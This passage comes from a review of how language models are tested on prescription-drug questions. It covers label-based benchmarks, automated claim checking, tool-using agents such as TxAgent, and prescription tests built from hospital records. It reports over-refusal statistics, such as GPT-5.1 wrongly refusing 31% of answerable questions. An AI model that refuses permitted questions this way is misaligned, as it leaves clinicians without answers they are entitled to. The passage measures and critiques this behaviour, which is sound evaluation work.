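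GPT-5.1's results are the clearest evidence that something besides the label's length lowered scores. It answered 52% of the multi-step questions correctly with no label. With the whole label, it answered only 46% correctly and wrongly refused 31%. GPT-5.2 also did worse with the label than without it. Length may still have caused some of the refusals, since a model may refuse when it misses the relevant passage. To separate the effect of length from that of the instructions, researchers would need to give models the right passage with the whole-label instructions, which *FDARxBench* does not do.

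When the label could not answer a question, models correctly refused 97% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false refusals but also answered 23% of the unanswerable questions, more than any other model. A developer who wants fewer unsupported answers may have to accept more false refusals.

The answer keys are also a problem because they came from short passages. Suppose a question written from the contraindications section of the flecainide label asks who should not take the drug. The key would mention advanced heart block. A model that read the whole label might add patients who recently had a heart attack, who are mentioned in other sections. The automated grader, whose own accuracy is uncertain, is instructed to count a serious contraindication as an error if it is missing from the key, so the safer answer would fail. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring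 may penalise fuller answers.

The models' scores when given the right passage suggest that faulty answer keys or grading limit how high any model can score. On factual questions, all ten models, from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, scored between 78% and 82%. On multi-step questions, the highest score with the right passages was from GPT-4o-mini, which had written the questions and answers from those same passages. Some of the roughly 20% of factual answers marked wrong may therefore have been correct but did not match the key.

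Citation scores have a similar weakness. Xiong and colleagues compared the passages that a model cited with the ones the question came from. The average F1 was 0.50 for factual questions and 0.39 for multi-step ones. But labels often repeat a fact, and a model that cites a different passage with the same fact gets no credit. Some citations marked wrong must therefore have supported the answer.

### Checking free text claim by claim

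No answer key is necessary if a program can check each claim directly against the label. In *Trustworthiness in Medical Product Question Answering by Large Language Models* (2024), Lopez-Martinez describes an early version of this method, developed at Amazon. Claude 3 Sonnet first answered 2,000 questions about 100 prescription drugs. The check then had four steps:

1. A program split each answer into sentences, and Claude split the sentences into claims. This produced 55,388 claims, an average of about 28 per answer.
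2. A smaller model assigned each claim to one of three label sections (indications, warnings or adverse reactions) or to a group called "other".
3. Claude read the drug's label and judged whether it supported each claim in the three sections. Claims in the "other" group skipped this step.
4. If any claim contradicted the label, the whole answer counted as defective.

To test the third step, Lopez-Martinez paired 453 claims first with the correct label and then with the label of a randomly chosen drug. A human annotator judged all 906 pairs. Claude correctly identified 93% of the supported claims and 81% of the unsupported ones. Real errors are often subtler than a claim about another drug. For example, a dose that the label gives for a different condition is much harder to spot, so Claude may catch fewer than 81% of the mistakes that matter most.

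Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If Claude wrongly rejects 7% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a faultless answer with 28 claims has a 0.93^28 ≈ 13% chance of having none rejected. A test that fails an answer for a single rejected claim would therefore fail about 87% of such answers.

The method would leave much of the answer about the woman on fluoxetine unchecked. Suppose that a program applies it to the seven claims from that answer, using the flecainide label:

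| Claim | Likely section | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide can prevent paroxysmal atrial fibrillation if there is no structural heart disease | Indications | Supported |
| The starting dose is 50 mg every 12 hours | Other | Not checked |
| Advanced heart block rules the drug out unless there is a pacemaker | Warnings or other | Supported if checked |
| Fluoxetine can raise flecainide levels | Warnings or other | Not supported if checked, since the label does not name fluoxetine |
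| Fluoxetine inhibits CYP2D6, which helps to break flecainide down | Other | Not checked |
| She needs three tests first | Warnings | Supported for potassium, unclear for the others |
| She should wait and take a beta blocker meanwhile | Other | Not checked |

The program would skip some claims, including the dose, which is the most important number in the answer. It might also count the interaction, the main reason for caution, as an error. Adding sections for dosage and interactions, and loading the fluoxetine label too, would solve both problems.

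Splitting an answer into claims can also remove information needed to check them. "The starting dose is 100 mg every 12 hours" is true of flecainide for sustained ventricular tachycardia but false for this woman's condition. Without the condition, a program that checks the claim against the label could justifiably mark it true or false. Each claim should therefore name the drug, the condition and the kind of patient.

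### Later versions of the claim check

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks answers against cancer treatment guidelines instead of drug labels, and corrects the errors it finds. The program retrieves seven passages for each claim and has GPT-4o judge the claim true or false. It rewrites false claims and checks them again, up to three times. It also treats the question as a source, so a statement such as "her pulse is 145" is not judged false merely because no guideline mentions it.

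The abstract reports that the program detected 80% of hallucinations, but that is close to the recall on the 50 questions that the researchers used to develop it (78%). On new questions, it did considerably worse:

| Questions | False claims caught (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Development set, prostate cancer | 78% | 66% |
| New questions, prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% |
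| Real cases from a hospital's cancer board | 46% | 85% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% |

The program missed about half of the false claims outside the development set. These miss rates are based on few false claims, since only about 1 to 6% of the claims in each set were invented or inaccurate. On the real cases, the program's corrections improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. Vladika and colleagues found that when the program wrongly flagged a true claim in this set, its rewrite made the claim false 17% of the time.

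Checking claims against a drug label also requires more verdicts than "true" and "false", because labels leave out many true things. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese collection of medical claims, sorts claims by whether the evidence supports them, partly supports them, refutes them, leaves them uncertain or does not apply to them. "Partly supported" would suit the claim about the woman's three tests.

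### Contradictions and gaps in CHECK

*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes CHECK, a system that tests whether a database supports each answer and whether the database contradicts it. The two results together give one of four verdicts. An answer is a fact if the database only supports it, and a hallucination if the database only contradicts it. If the database does neither, the verdict is a coverage gap. If it appears to do both, the verdict is a judgment error.

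In the flecainide case, the claim about fluoxetine would be a coverage gap if checked against the flecainide label alone, so a pharmacist would know to look elsewhere. The claim that the starting dose is 100 mg every 12 hours states no condition, so it could be marked both supported and contradicted, which would show that it is incomplete.

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues tested CHECK on clinical trials instead of drug labels. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer 15 questions about each of 100 trials, such as who could take part and what the main result was. For each trial, the model received the title, the full record from a public register, or a summary of that record.

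| What the model received | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

According to its abstract, CHECK reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. This compares a model that saw only a trial's title with one that had a summary of the trial. The full record alone lowered the rate to 3.6%, so most of the reduction came from giving the model more than the title. The further drop to 0.3% is hard to interpret because the same Llama model wrote the summaries, answered the questions from them and judged its answers against them. A mistake in a summary would reappear in the answer and count as a fact.

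CHECK has a second component for answers that the database does not cover. It compares the probabilities that several models assign to the words of an answer, on the theory that these are more similar for true statements than for invented ones. Given one false and one true answer about the trials, it rates the false one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. Its training examples came from answers based on titles, which were often false, and answers based on summaries, which were mostly true, so it may have partly learned to recognise answers written without a summary. But it did just as well on a separate collection of true and invented statements about diseases, which suggests that it also learned something more general. It offers little protection against a mistake that all the models share, such as a common but outdated dose.

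### Whether cited sources support the claims

Many models now cite web pages or research papers, and a reader can compare each claim with the source beside it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, automated this comparison in a program called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote questions from medical web pages, and each tested model answered them with a list of sources. The program then split the answers into statements, downloaded the sources and had GPT-4 compare every statement with every source in the same answer. Three statements and two sources, for example, make six comparisons. The program reports three figures:

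- the share of web addresses that lead to a readable page
- the share of statements that at least one source supports
- the share of answers in which every statement has support

To test GPT-4 as a judge, three doctors reviewed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used the program to test seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported.

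These two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. In the 2024 study, doctors checked 330 statements from 72 GPT-4 answers, or about 4.6 per answer. If 30% of statements lacked support and were spread at random over answers of that length, only about 19% of the answers (0.7^4.6) would be fully supported, but slightly more than half were. Some answers probably had poor sources throughout.

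SourceCheckup passes a claim if any source cited in the answer supports it. If an answer about the woman cited both drug labels but attached the flecainide label to the claim about fluoxetine and CYP2D6, the claim would pass because the fluoxetine label supports it. But a true statement fails if none of the cited pages supports it. The 30% is therefore a rate of poor sourcing, and the rate of false medical statements could be much lower.

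The models in that study are now old, and later results are harder to compare. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 49.34% of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines matched the PubMed record in every detail. The researchers call this an upper bound on reliability because they did not test whether the papers supported the claims. However, they counted citations with small typing errors as failures even if a reader could still find the paper, so the share of useful citations could be higher or lower than 49%.

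Unlike SourceCheckup, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) checks each claim against the sources cited for that claim. Its "fabrication rate" is the share of claims that have no citation or do not follow from their cited sources. The judge is a newer model, GPT-5.5. The measure can detect when a model gives the right answer but invents the justification, which a test that marks only final answers would miss.

### Extracting side effects and doses from labels

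Every claim check depends on a model that can read a label accurately. Researchers test this directly by asking a model to list the side effects in a label and comparing its list with one that experts made by hand.

In *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe AskFDALabel, a system they built at the FDA. The system finds a drug's latest label through an ordinary database search and gives the text to Llama 3.1 70B, which runs on the agency's own computers. They tested it on 200 labels in which staff at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health had marked more than 26,000 side effects.

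The system's F1 score was 0.83 when only identical terms counted as matches, and 0.91 when a language model also accepted terms with similar meanings. Some of those matches were lenient. In one published example, the model accepted "injection site reaction" as a match for "infusion-related reaction". An injection site reaction is usually a local problem such as swelling, while an infusion-related reaction can affect the whole body and become dangerous.

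The system also sorted 211 drugs by whether their labels indicated a risk of liver injury. It agreed with earlier expert judgements on 153 of the 154 drugs the experts had called risky and 44 of the 57 they had called safe. Wu and colleagues reviewed the 13 drugs that only the system had called risky and concluded that the system was right about seven. Four of those seven labels had changed since the experts read them. Ketamine's, for example, gained a passage on liver injury in 2021. Counting the seven as correct raised F1 from 0.96 to 0.98. But the researchers reviewed only the disagreements, so any errors the system shared with the experts still counted as correct.

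Gisladottir and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, without special training, extracted side effects well from more than 1,000 drug labels, according to Ghavimi's summary in *Facilitated Access to Drug Safety Information*.

Doses appear to be harder because a number means little without its context. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a program that searched FDA labels for doses and recorded what each one was for. In an audit of 100 records, 81% were strictly correct and 88% had the right number, so about 7% had the right number but some other error. Typical errors included recording a maintenance dose as a maximum, or an adult dose as one for children. Accepting flecainide's tachycardia dose for atrial fibrillation would be the same kind of mistake.

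Reported accuracy is much higher for extraction in general. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 97.7% of 128,906 items extracted from FDA labels as fully correct. The two results do not conflict, because the items were different and a model judged them. The figure for doses is more relevant to drug recommendations.

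### Omissions, alternatives and the patient

A model can get full marks on a claim check by writing very little. "Flecainide can prevent paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, and the starting dose is 50 mg every 12 hours" contains two claims that the label supports. It would be a dangerous reply to the woman's doctor, because it does not mention fluoxetine or the tests she needs. To detect the omission, a tester needs a list of what a good answer should include. *MedAgent-R1* uses lists written by doctors and scores how much a model's claims overlap with them. The lists take time to write, and a model can lose marks for sound reasoning that the doctors did not include.

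Labels are also little help in choosing between drugs. Each describes one product, and a drug can be approved for a use without being the best choice for it. The questions in *FDARxBench* never require a model to compare two labels. If the model had recommended another drug for the woman's heart rhythm, a claim check could confirm that the drug's label lists atrial fibrillation, but it couldn't show whether the drug was better than flecainide. Treatment guidelines compare drugs more directly, which is an advantage of Vladika and colleagues' approach.

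The last gap in these tests is information about the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. The third depends on facts that no drug label contains. The flecainide label can be used to confirm that doctors should correct low potassium before starting the drug, but only a blood test can show whether the woman's potassium is low.

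*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks generated clinical text against the patient's own health record. Such a program could catch the error if a model reported a normal potassium level when the record showed a low one. If nobody had measured the patient's potassium, the record would contain nothing to contradict the model, and the doctor would have to notice that the test was missing.

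## Question sets with fixed answers for choosing and dosing drugs

Some researchers test how well a model chooses between drugs, which checking claims against a label does not do. They describe a patient, ask the model to pick a drug or a dose, and mark the reply against a set answer. Marking is quick and the same for every model, but the results are only as reliable as the set answers. Test writers have taken these answers from drug labels, databases, examinations, and hospital doctors' prescriptions.

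### How TxAgent looks up a drug

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TxAgent*, describe a language model that consults drug information before it answers. They built it at Harvard from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and connected it to 211 tools. Each tool is a short program that sends a query to an outside database and returns the matching text. The databases include openFDA, a public FDA data service that includes the text of drug labels, and Open Targets, which links drugs with diseases and genes.

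TxAgent works through a question in a loop:

1. It writes a note on what it needs to know next.
2. It describes the kind of tool that would help, and a search program returns the tools whose descriptions match best.
3. It chooses one or more of these tools and fills in the inputs, such as a drug's name.
4. The tools fetch the text, which TxAgent adds to its notes.
5. It returns to step 1, or writes its answer if it has enough information.

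In one published example, a patient taking Prozac (fluoxetine) is considering Xolremdi (mavorixafor), a drug for a rare immune disorder called WHIM syndrome. TxAgent looked up Xolremdi's contraindications and found that patients must not take it with drugs that depend on the enzyme CYP2D6 to clear them from the body. It then looked up Prozac's interactions and found that CYP2D6 breaks Prozac down and that Prozac also inhibits the enzyme. It advised against the combination.

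The advice may well be right, but the reasoning is incomplete. An enzyme that breaks down a drug may not be essential to its removal, because other enzymes may break it down too, and TxAgent did not check how far this applies to fluoxetine (Prozac). Gao and colleagues also give two opposite explanations of the interaction. They write in their results that Xolremdi raises the level of Prozac, but in their discussion that Prozac alters the metabolism of Xolremdi. An answer with either explanation would pass a test that marks only the final choice.

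### Five test sets written from labels

Gao and colleagues tested TxAgent on five sets of multiple-choice questions, most with four or five options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the questions and answers from FDA label text, and people then reviewed them. The last column shows the score of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, whichever did better without tools.

| Test set | Questions | Content | TxAgent | Better of the two models |
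|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugPC | 3,168 | Facts from 11 parts of the label, such as warnings and dosage | 93.8% | 76.4% |
| BrandPC | 3,168 | DrugPC with brand names | 93.6% | 73.0% |
| GenericPC | 3,168 | DrugPC with generic names | 93.7% | 77.3% |
| DescriptionPC | 626 | DrugPC with a description in place of the drug's name | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| TreatmentPC | 456 | The best treatment for a described patient | 86.8% | 74.1% |

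TreatmentPC is the smallest set and the closest to the task of recommending a drug. To write a question, Gao and colleagues listed the treatments for a disease, compared their labels and described a patient for whom only one treatment was suitable, such as a pregnant woman. TxAgent's score on this set fell from 86.8% to 73.5% when the researchers allowed it only one step instead of letting it look things up repeatedly.

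DrugPC and TreatmentPC also have an "open-ended" version, in which the model first answers without seeing any options. It then receives the options and picks the one that fits its answer, and only that choice is scored. In this version, TxAgent scored 92.1% on DrugPC, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. On TreatmentPC, it scored 75.0%, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4o and 67.5% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason at length.

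When the answer options were hidden, TxAgent's score fell by less than 2 points on DrugPC but by almost 12 on TreatmentPC. Most DrugPC questions concern one drug, so the model can look up that drug's label without seeing the options. To choose a treatment, it first has to generate candidates. The answer options provide them, but a doctor who asks what to prescribe usually has no such list.

DescriptionPC gives a rough idea of how much the options reveal. The model must name the drug from its description and then answer a question about it, and it scores only if it gets both right. Gao and colleagues also report each part separately:

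| | Named the drug | Chose the right option | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxAgent | 60.1% | 90.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 85.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.6% | 85.3% | 20.1% |

TxAgent named the wrong drug for 39.9% of the questions but still chose the right option for about 85% of those (33.9 / 39.9). The figure was also 85% for both of the other models. Llama did no better when it identified the drug correctly (20.1 / 23.6 ≈ 85%). Part of the reason may be harmless, since similar drugs often have the same warnings. But a model can evidently answer many of these questions from the description and the options without identifying the drug.

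### How far the training and test questions were separate

A model can score well by remembering test questions or their answers. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues left drugs approved after 2023 out of TxAgent's training data and built the tests around drugs approved in 2024. The underlying Llama model has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so TxAgent could not have memorised, for example, the label of Bizengri, a cancer drug that the FDA approved in December 2024.

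The tests ask about different drugs from those in TxAgent's training questions, though older drugs such as aspirin still appear among the answer options. The style of question is the same, because one program wrote both the tests and the 85,340 training questions from the same kinds of label text. TxAgent had therefore been trained on this type of question with these tools, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had not.

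The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven because only TxAgent could read the labels. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced TxAgent's tools with GPT-4o, which answered each query from memory. TxAgent's DrugPC score fell from 93.8% to 72.7%, slightly below GPT-4o's own score. Most of TxAgent's lead on label facts therefore seems to come from access to the labels.

Two other small models, ToolACE and WattTool, had access to all the tools but scored 31% and 35% on DrugPC. They gave no valid answer to about 60% of the questions, often because they repeated the same query until they ran out of steps. Their valid answers were right roughly 85% of the time. The models apparently had more trouble operating the tools than understanding the text, though the questions they finished may have been easier.

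### The CURE-Bench competition

The Harvard group then used its question-writing system for a public competition at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. NeurIPS's *CURE-Bench* describes two tracks, one for models that use only their internal knowledge and one for models that call tools. By December 2025, 398 teams had made 3,383 submissions, according to Zitnik Lab's *CUREBench* (2025).

Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025) report in *MedAI* that the final test set had 2,491 questions. In 779, the model saw the options from the start. In 1,474, it wrote a free answer and then picked an option, as in TxAgent's open-ended tests. The other 238 asked for free text alone, so about nine in ten questions ended with the model choosing a lettered option.

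The competition's website, CURE-Bench (2025), announced a ranking based on a weighted sum of several measures:

- accuracy, including tasks in which every intermediate step must be right
- stability when the wording of a question or the order of its options changes
- efficiency, measured by the amount of text a model processes and its use of tools
- the quality of the reasoning, as judged by other AI models

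Clinicians and pharmacists were also to review the top five to ten teams and disqualify any that had gamed the measures. mims-harvard's *CURE-Bench Starter Kit* (2025) told entrants in the final round that the organisers would announce the final metrics with the results.

The CureAgent team came second in the tool-using track with 83.8% accuracy, according to its project page, *CureAgent*, by June01. In the track without tools, a team from York University in Canada came third. It instructed existing models, including GPT-5, to identify the patient, disease and drugs, check for interactions and contraindications, and rule out unsafe options before answering, according to York University's *Award places York U among world leaders in medical AI research, innovation* (2026).

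CureAgent's creators also ran other systems on the final test set. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *CureAgent*, report these accuracies:

| System | What it could consult | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 29.7% |
| TxAgent | Drug tools | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Web search | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nothing | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Web search | 81.3% |
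| CureAgent | Drug tools | 81.4% |
| CureAgent | Drug tools and web search | 83.8% |

CureAgent runs TxAgent 30 times, in three groups of ten, to collect evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, answers the question once from each group's evidence, and the majority answer becomes the final one. With web search as its only tool, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after the competition, came within 3 points of CureAgent's score.

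TxAgent's 69.3% is far below the scores its creators reported on their own tests. TxAgent also did better on the competition's practice questions. Xie and Zhang report 92.0% accuracy on those questions in one comparison, but they also count 73 errors in 413 questions, which implies 82%. They suspect the final test had more complex cases.

Some of the variation in scores has little to do with medicine. On the competition's first test set, TxAgent scored from 56.7% to 65.2% depending on its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. Increasing the number of tools from just over 200 to more than 600 lowered its score on the practice questions from 92.0% to 87.5%. Gao and colleagues had found that adding tools helped, but they tested no more than 211. Differences of a few points between systems may therefore reflect their configuration.

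Some errors in these tests are also not mistakes about drugs. Of TxAgent's 73 wrong answers on the practice questions, 14 could not be read by the marking program, and 9 did not follow the instructions, for instance because they gave free text instead of a letter. Xie and Zhang classed 48 as failures of reasoning or retrieval. In most of those, TxAgent had found enough evidence to answer correctly but failed to use it.

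### Failed tool calls and reordered options

Cofala and colleagues, the MedAI team from the L3S Research Center in Germany, found three recurring problems in how TxAgent used its tools. It repeated calls because it had misnamed an input, it chose the wrong tool when a better one was in the search results, and some of its calls did not return the expected information.

They gave TxAgent another tool that fetches a drug's complete label from DailyMed. The openFDA tools return one part of a label at a time, so a broad question may take several calls, each of which can fail. TxAgent scored higher with DailyMed than with any other method they tried. In *FDARxBench*, models did worse with a whole label than with the right passage, but TxAgent's alternative to the whole label was often an incomplete set of passages that it had to find for itself. The drawback of using whole labels is that TxAgent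 has much more text to process.

Cofala and colleagues then gave other models the text that TxAgent had retrieved in one run. They asked each question twice, the second time with the options in a different order. Accuracy generally fell the second time, and the occasional gains were smaller than the losses. A model that chose purely by content would have scored about the same both times, so some of the original correct answers probably depended on the option's position.

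### When the question, the answer and the tool share a source

GPT-4o wrote DrugPC's questions and answers from FDA labels, and TxAgent also retrieves FDA labels to answer them. If a label is wrong or out of date, the set answer will have the same fault, so TxAgent will get the mark for repeating it and a model with better information would lose the mark. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can find and read the right passage, but weak evidence that its advice is clinically correct.

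One sample question that Gao and colleagues published describes a 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a past heart attack who takes a beta blocker. The model must add a drug to reduce her cardiovascular risk further, and the options are sitagliptin, Altace (ramipril), Katerzia (amlodipine) and aspirin. The set answer is ramipril. According to the explanation, ramipril is indicated for reducing the risk of heart attack, stroke and death in high-risk patients aged 55 or over, which fits her well. But aspirin is also a standard treatment after a heart attack, and the question does not specify whether she already takes it. Many cardiologists would want her on both drugs, yet a model that chose aspirin would be marked wrong.

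In another question, a 12-year-old boy has alopecia areata, which causes patchy hair loss, and inherited high cholesterol. The model must decide which drug he should avoid because of side effects in children. The set answer is triamcinolone, a steroid. DeepSeek-R1 replied that doctors usually inject triamcinolone into the affected skin or apply it as a cream, so little reaches the rest of the body. It concluded that the boy could take either drug. Gao and colleagues call this response a hallucination. TxAgent chose triamcinolone and cited label warnings about hormone suppression and raised pressure in the skull.

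The warnings are real, but a warning is weaker than a contraindication, and the risk depends heavily on how the patient takes the drug, which the question does not specify. DeepSeek-R1's answer is closer to how dermatologists treat the disease, but it was marked wrong because it did not follow the label text on which the question was based.

The experiment with saved text also suggests that these questions largely test reading comprehension. Cofala and colleagues found that even models with 4 billion parameters, about half the size of TxAgent, achieved high accuracy when given the retrieved text. Small models have limited medical knowledge, so the text must have supplied most of what they needed.

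Any prescribing tool still needs to be able to look things up, as the low *FDARxBench* scores without a label showed. For a new drug, the label may be almost the only source. In one of TxAgent's published examples, a 70-year-old man with schizophrenia wants to know the highest dose of Cobenfy, which the FDA approved in 2024. The label's limit for older patients is 100 mg of one ingredient and 20 mg of the other twice a day, compared with 125 mg and 30 mg for younger adults. A model that failed to find the lower limit could recommend an overdose.

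A low score on a label-based test is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot find the dose on the label is unsafe to rely on for doses. A high-scoring model still needs a test whose answers come from other sources. The expert review planned for CURE-Bench would have been a step towards such a test, because its criteria included agreement with current medical practice and whether an answer left out anything that would change the treatment.

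### Answers from databases and examinations

*RxSafeBench* takes its answers from a database of contraindications and interactions. This avoids dependence on any one label, but gaps in the database and disagreements with other databases can still distort the scores. Medical licensing examinations provide answers that experts have already agreed on. *MedQA*, a widely used collection of questions from the US examination, no longer separates the leading models well. The eight models from OpenAI and Google that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared in *RxEval* had all scored above 89% on *MedQA*.

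Examination questions are also much tidier than a patient's notes. The median *MedQA* question has 239 tokens and contains little beyond the facts a candidate needs. Chen and colleagues wanted a test that required the model to find the relevant facts among many others, so they took their cases from hospital records.

### Prescriptions from hospital records

*RxEval* has 1,547 questions about 584 patients whose records come from MIMIC-IV, a public research database of anonymised records from a US hospital. Each question describes one moment when a doctor prescribed medication. The model receives the patient's history, allergies and usual drugs, followed by a timeline of test results, scans, procedures and earlier prescriptions. It must select every suitable option from a list in which each option is a drug with a dose and a route, such as oral or intravenous.

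Earlier tests based on hospital records were cruder. They gave the model a list of diagnosis codes and asked for every class of drug the patient received during the whole stay. Chen and colleagues point out that heparin and enoxaparin belong to the same class, although only heparin is safe in severe kidney disease. Prescriptions also change during a stay. The sets of drugs that doctors prescribed at two different times in one stay overlapped by only 5% on average.

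The drugs that the doctor really prescribed are the correct options. To produce wrong options that are hard to rule out, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 models in three steps:

1. One model explains the real prescription as a chain of facts and inferences. For example, a scan suggests pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic, but he is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor chose levofloxacin.
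2. A model changes or ignores one link and prescribes accordingly. Without the allergy, amoxicillin-clavulanate becomes the natural choice.
3. A model checks that the record proves the new drug wrong and that nobody could rule it out without knowing this patient.

Each question combines the correct drugs with five wrong ones. These are some of the results for the 16 models that Chen and colleagues tested, with F1 calculated for each question and then averaged:

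| Model | All choices right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 76.5% | 84.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 79.2% | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 80.4% | 69.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 40.0% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 57.9% | 68.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 36.7% | 71.5% | 45.2% |
| Random choice | 1.1% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 31.3% |

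The abstract gives 46.1% as the best share of fully correct answers, but GPT-5 reached 48.7%, which still means it got more than half of the questions at least partly wrong. Questions with several correct drugs were much harder. GPT-5 was fully correct on 69.2% of questions with one correct drug and on 6.0% of those with seven or more.

Gemini 3.1 Pro selected more of the prescribed drugs than GPT-5, but also more of the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues designed the wrong options to be unsuitable for the patient, so selecting fewer drugs, as GPT-5 did, might be safer in some cases, but in others omitting a prescribed drug would do more harm.

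Models trained further on medical questions scored only 1.2 to 2.2 points of F1 higher than comparable general ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that *RxEval* requires reasoning about the patient's course over time, but another of their experiments only partly supports this. GPT-5 Mini's F1 fell from 71.3% with the full record to 63.9% without the entire hospital timeline, and to 62.9% with the timeline but without the patient's history and allergies. Both parts of the record help, but the model could often pick suitable drugs when one of them was missing.

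The number of options may also be a clue. Each question has five wrong options, so a list of seven has two correct ones. The models in this study had no examples from which to learn this pattern, but training a model on such questions could raise its score without improving its prescribing.

### Overlooked facts and missed inferences

Chen and colleagues examined some of the mistakes made by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and described two types. One is the oversight error, in which the model fails to use a fact stated plainly in the record. GPT-5.4 selected enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Gemini 3.1 Pro selected concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood glucose was already high.

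In a reasoning error, the model has the facts but does not draw the necessary conclusion. GPT-5.4 selected intravenous magnesium for a patient with a creatinine level of 2.3 mg per decilitre, which indicates poor kidney function. The kidneys remove magnesium from the body, so it can accumulate in such a patient. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro selected labetalol, which lowers blood pressure, instead of a treatment for the alcohol withdrawal that was raising the patient's blood pressure.

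To find out why models overlook allergies, Chen and colleagues collected 137 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash had selected a drug that the patient was allergic to. They asked each question again with the allergy list repeated at the end. In 117 cases (85%), the model then avoided every drug the patient was allergic to. In those cases, the model must therefore have been able to identify the original drug as unsuitable for someone with the allergy, and had probably overlooked the allergy in a long record.

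As an easy safeguard, a hospital's software could therefore place the patient's allergies next to every question. However, repeating the list also signals to the model that allergies matter for this question. The experiment counted a case as fixed even if the rest of the new answer was wrong, and it did not include the two strongest models. Repeating a fact is also unlikely to help with reasoning errors, because someone must first work out which fact to repeat.

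### Why the recorded prescription may not be the right answer

Many conditions have more than one good treatment. Chen and colleagues give the example of heart failure, for which a doctor might reasonably choose either metoprolol or carvedilol. If models answered freely, a test based on records would mark one of these drugs wrong whenever the doctor had chosen the other. Giving models a list of options avoids this problem as long as no "wrong" option is a reasonable alternative.

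A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable. If 3.2% of all wrong options are debatable and the debatable ones are spread at random, about 15% of questions (1 − 0.968^5) contain at least one. A model that selected a debatable option would not get full marks, even if its choice was defensible.

The physician did not review the options that count as correct, but a GPT-5 model checked them indirectly by rejecting prescriptions that the record did not justify. This probably removed some bad prescriptions, but it would also have removed good ones based on what the doctor saw at the bedside or what the patient said. The remaining questions are ones where a language model could explain the doctor's decision, so they may be easier for language models than ordinary prescribing.

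Medical records also contain doctors' mistakes. Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation had been in this database and her doctor had started flecainide at 100 mg twice a day. Unless the automated check flagged that this was double the labelled starting dose and that she took fluoxetine, the prescription would become part of the answer key. A model that left it out would lose marks for making the safer decision. If the doctor had instead forgotten a drug she needed, that drug would not be among the correct options, and a model would get no credit for suggesting it.

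Local prescribing habits affect the answers too. Chen and colleagues note that all the records come from one US hospital and that some of the drugs may be unavailable elsewhere. Hospitals also stock and prefer different drugs, so a prescription can depend on the pharmacy's supply as well as the patient's needs.

Unlike a label, the record shows what happened after a drug was prescribed. A doctor who stops a drug the next morning may have decided that it was a mistake, and a blood test may show that a dose was too high. *RxEval* uses only events before each prescription and treats the prescription as correct. A later version could discard prescriptions that doctors soon reversed, although a reversal can also mean that the drug had worked.

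## Checks against biomedical knowledge graphs

Evaluators can use a knowledge graph to check whether a model's reasons for recommending a drug are true, without a prepared answer. A multiple-choice key or a recorded prescription can show only whether the model chose the expected drug. A program can turn each claim in a rationale into a triple, such as (fluoxetine, inhibits, CYP2D6), and search the graph for facts that connect the two entities. The method suits claims about mechanisms and interactions, which often combine facts from several documents.

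### Scoring a claim by its shortest path

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, describe a program of this kind called FAITH. It works in five steps:

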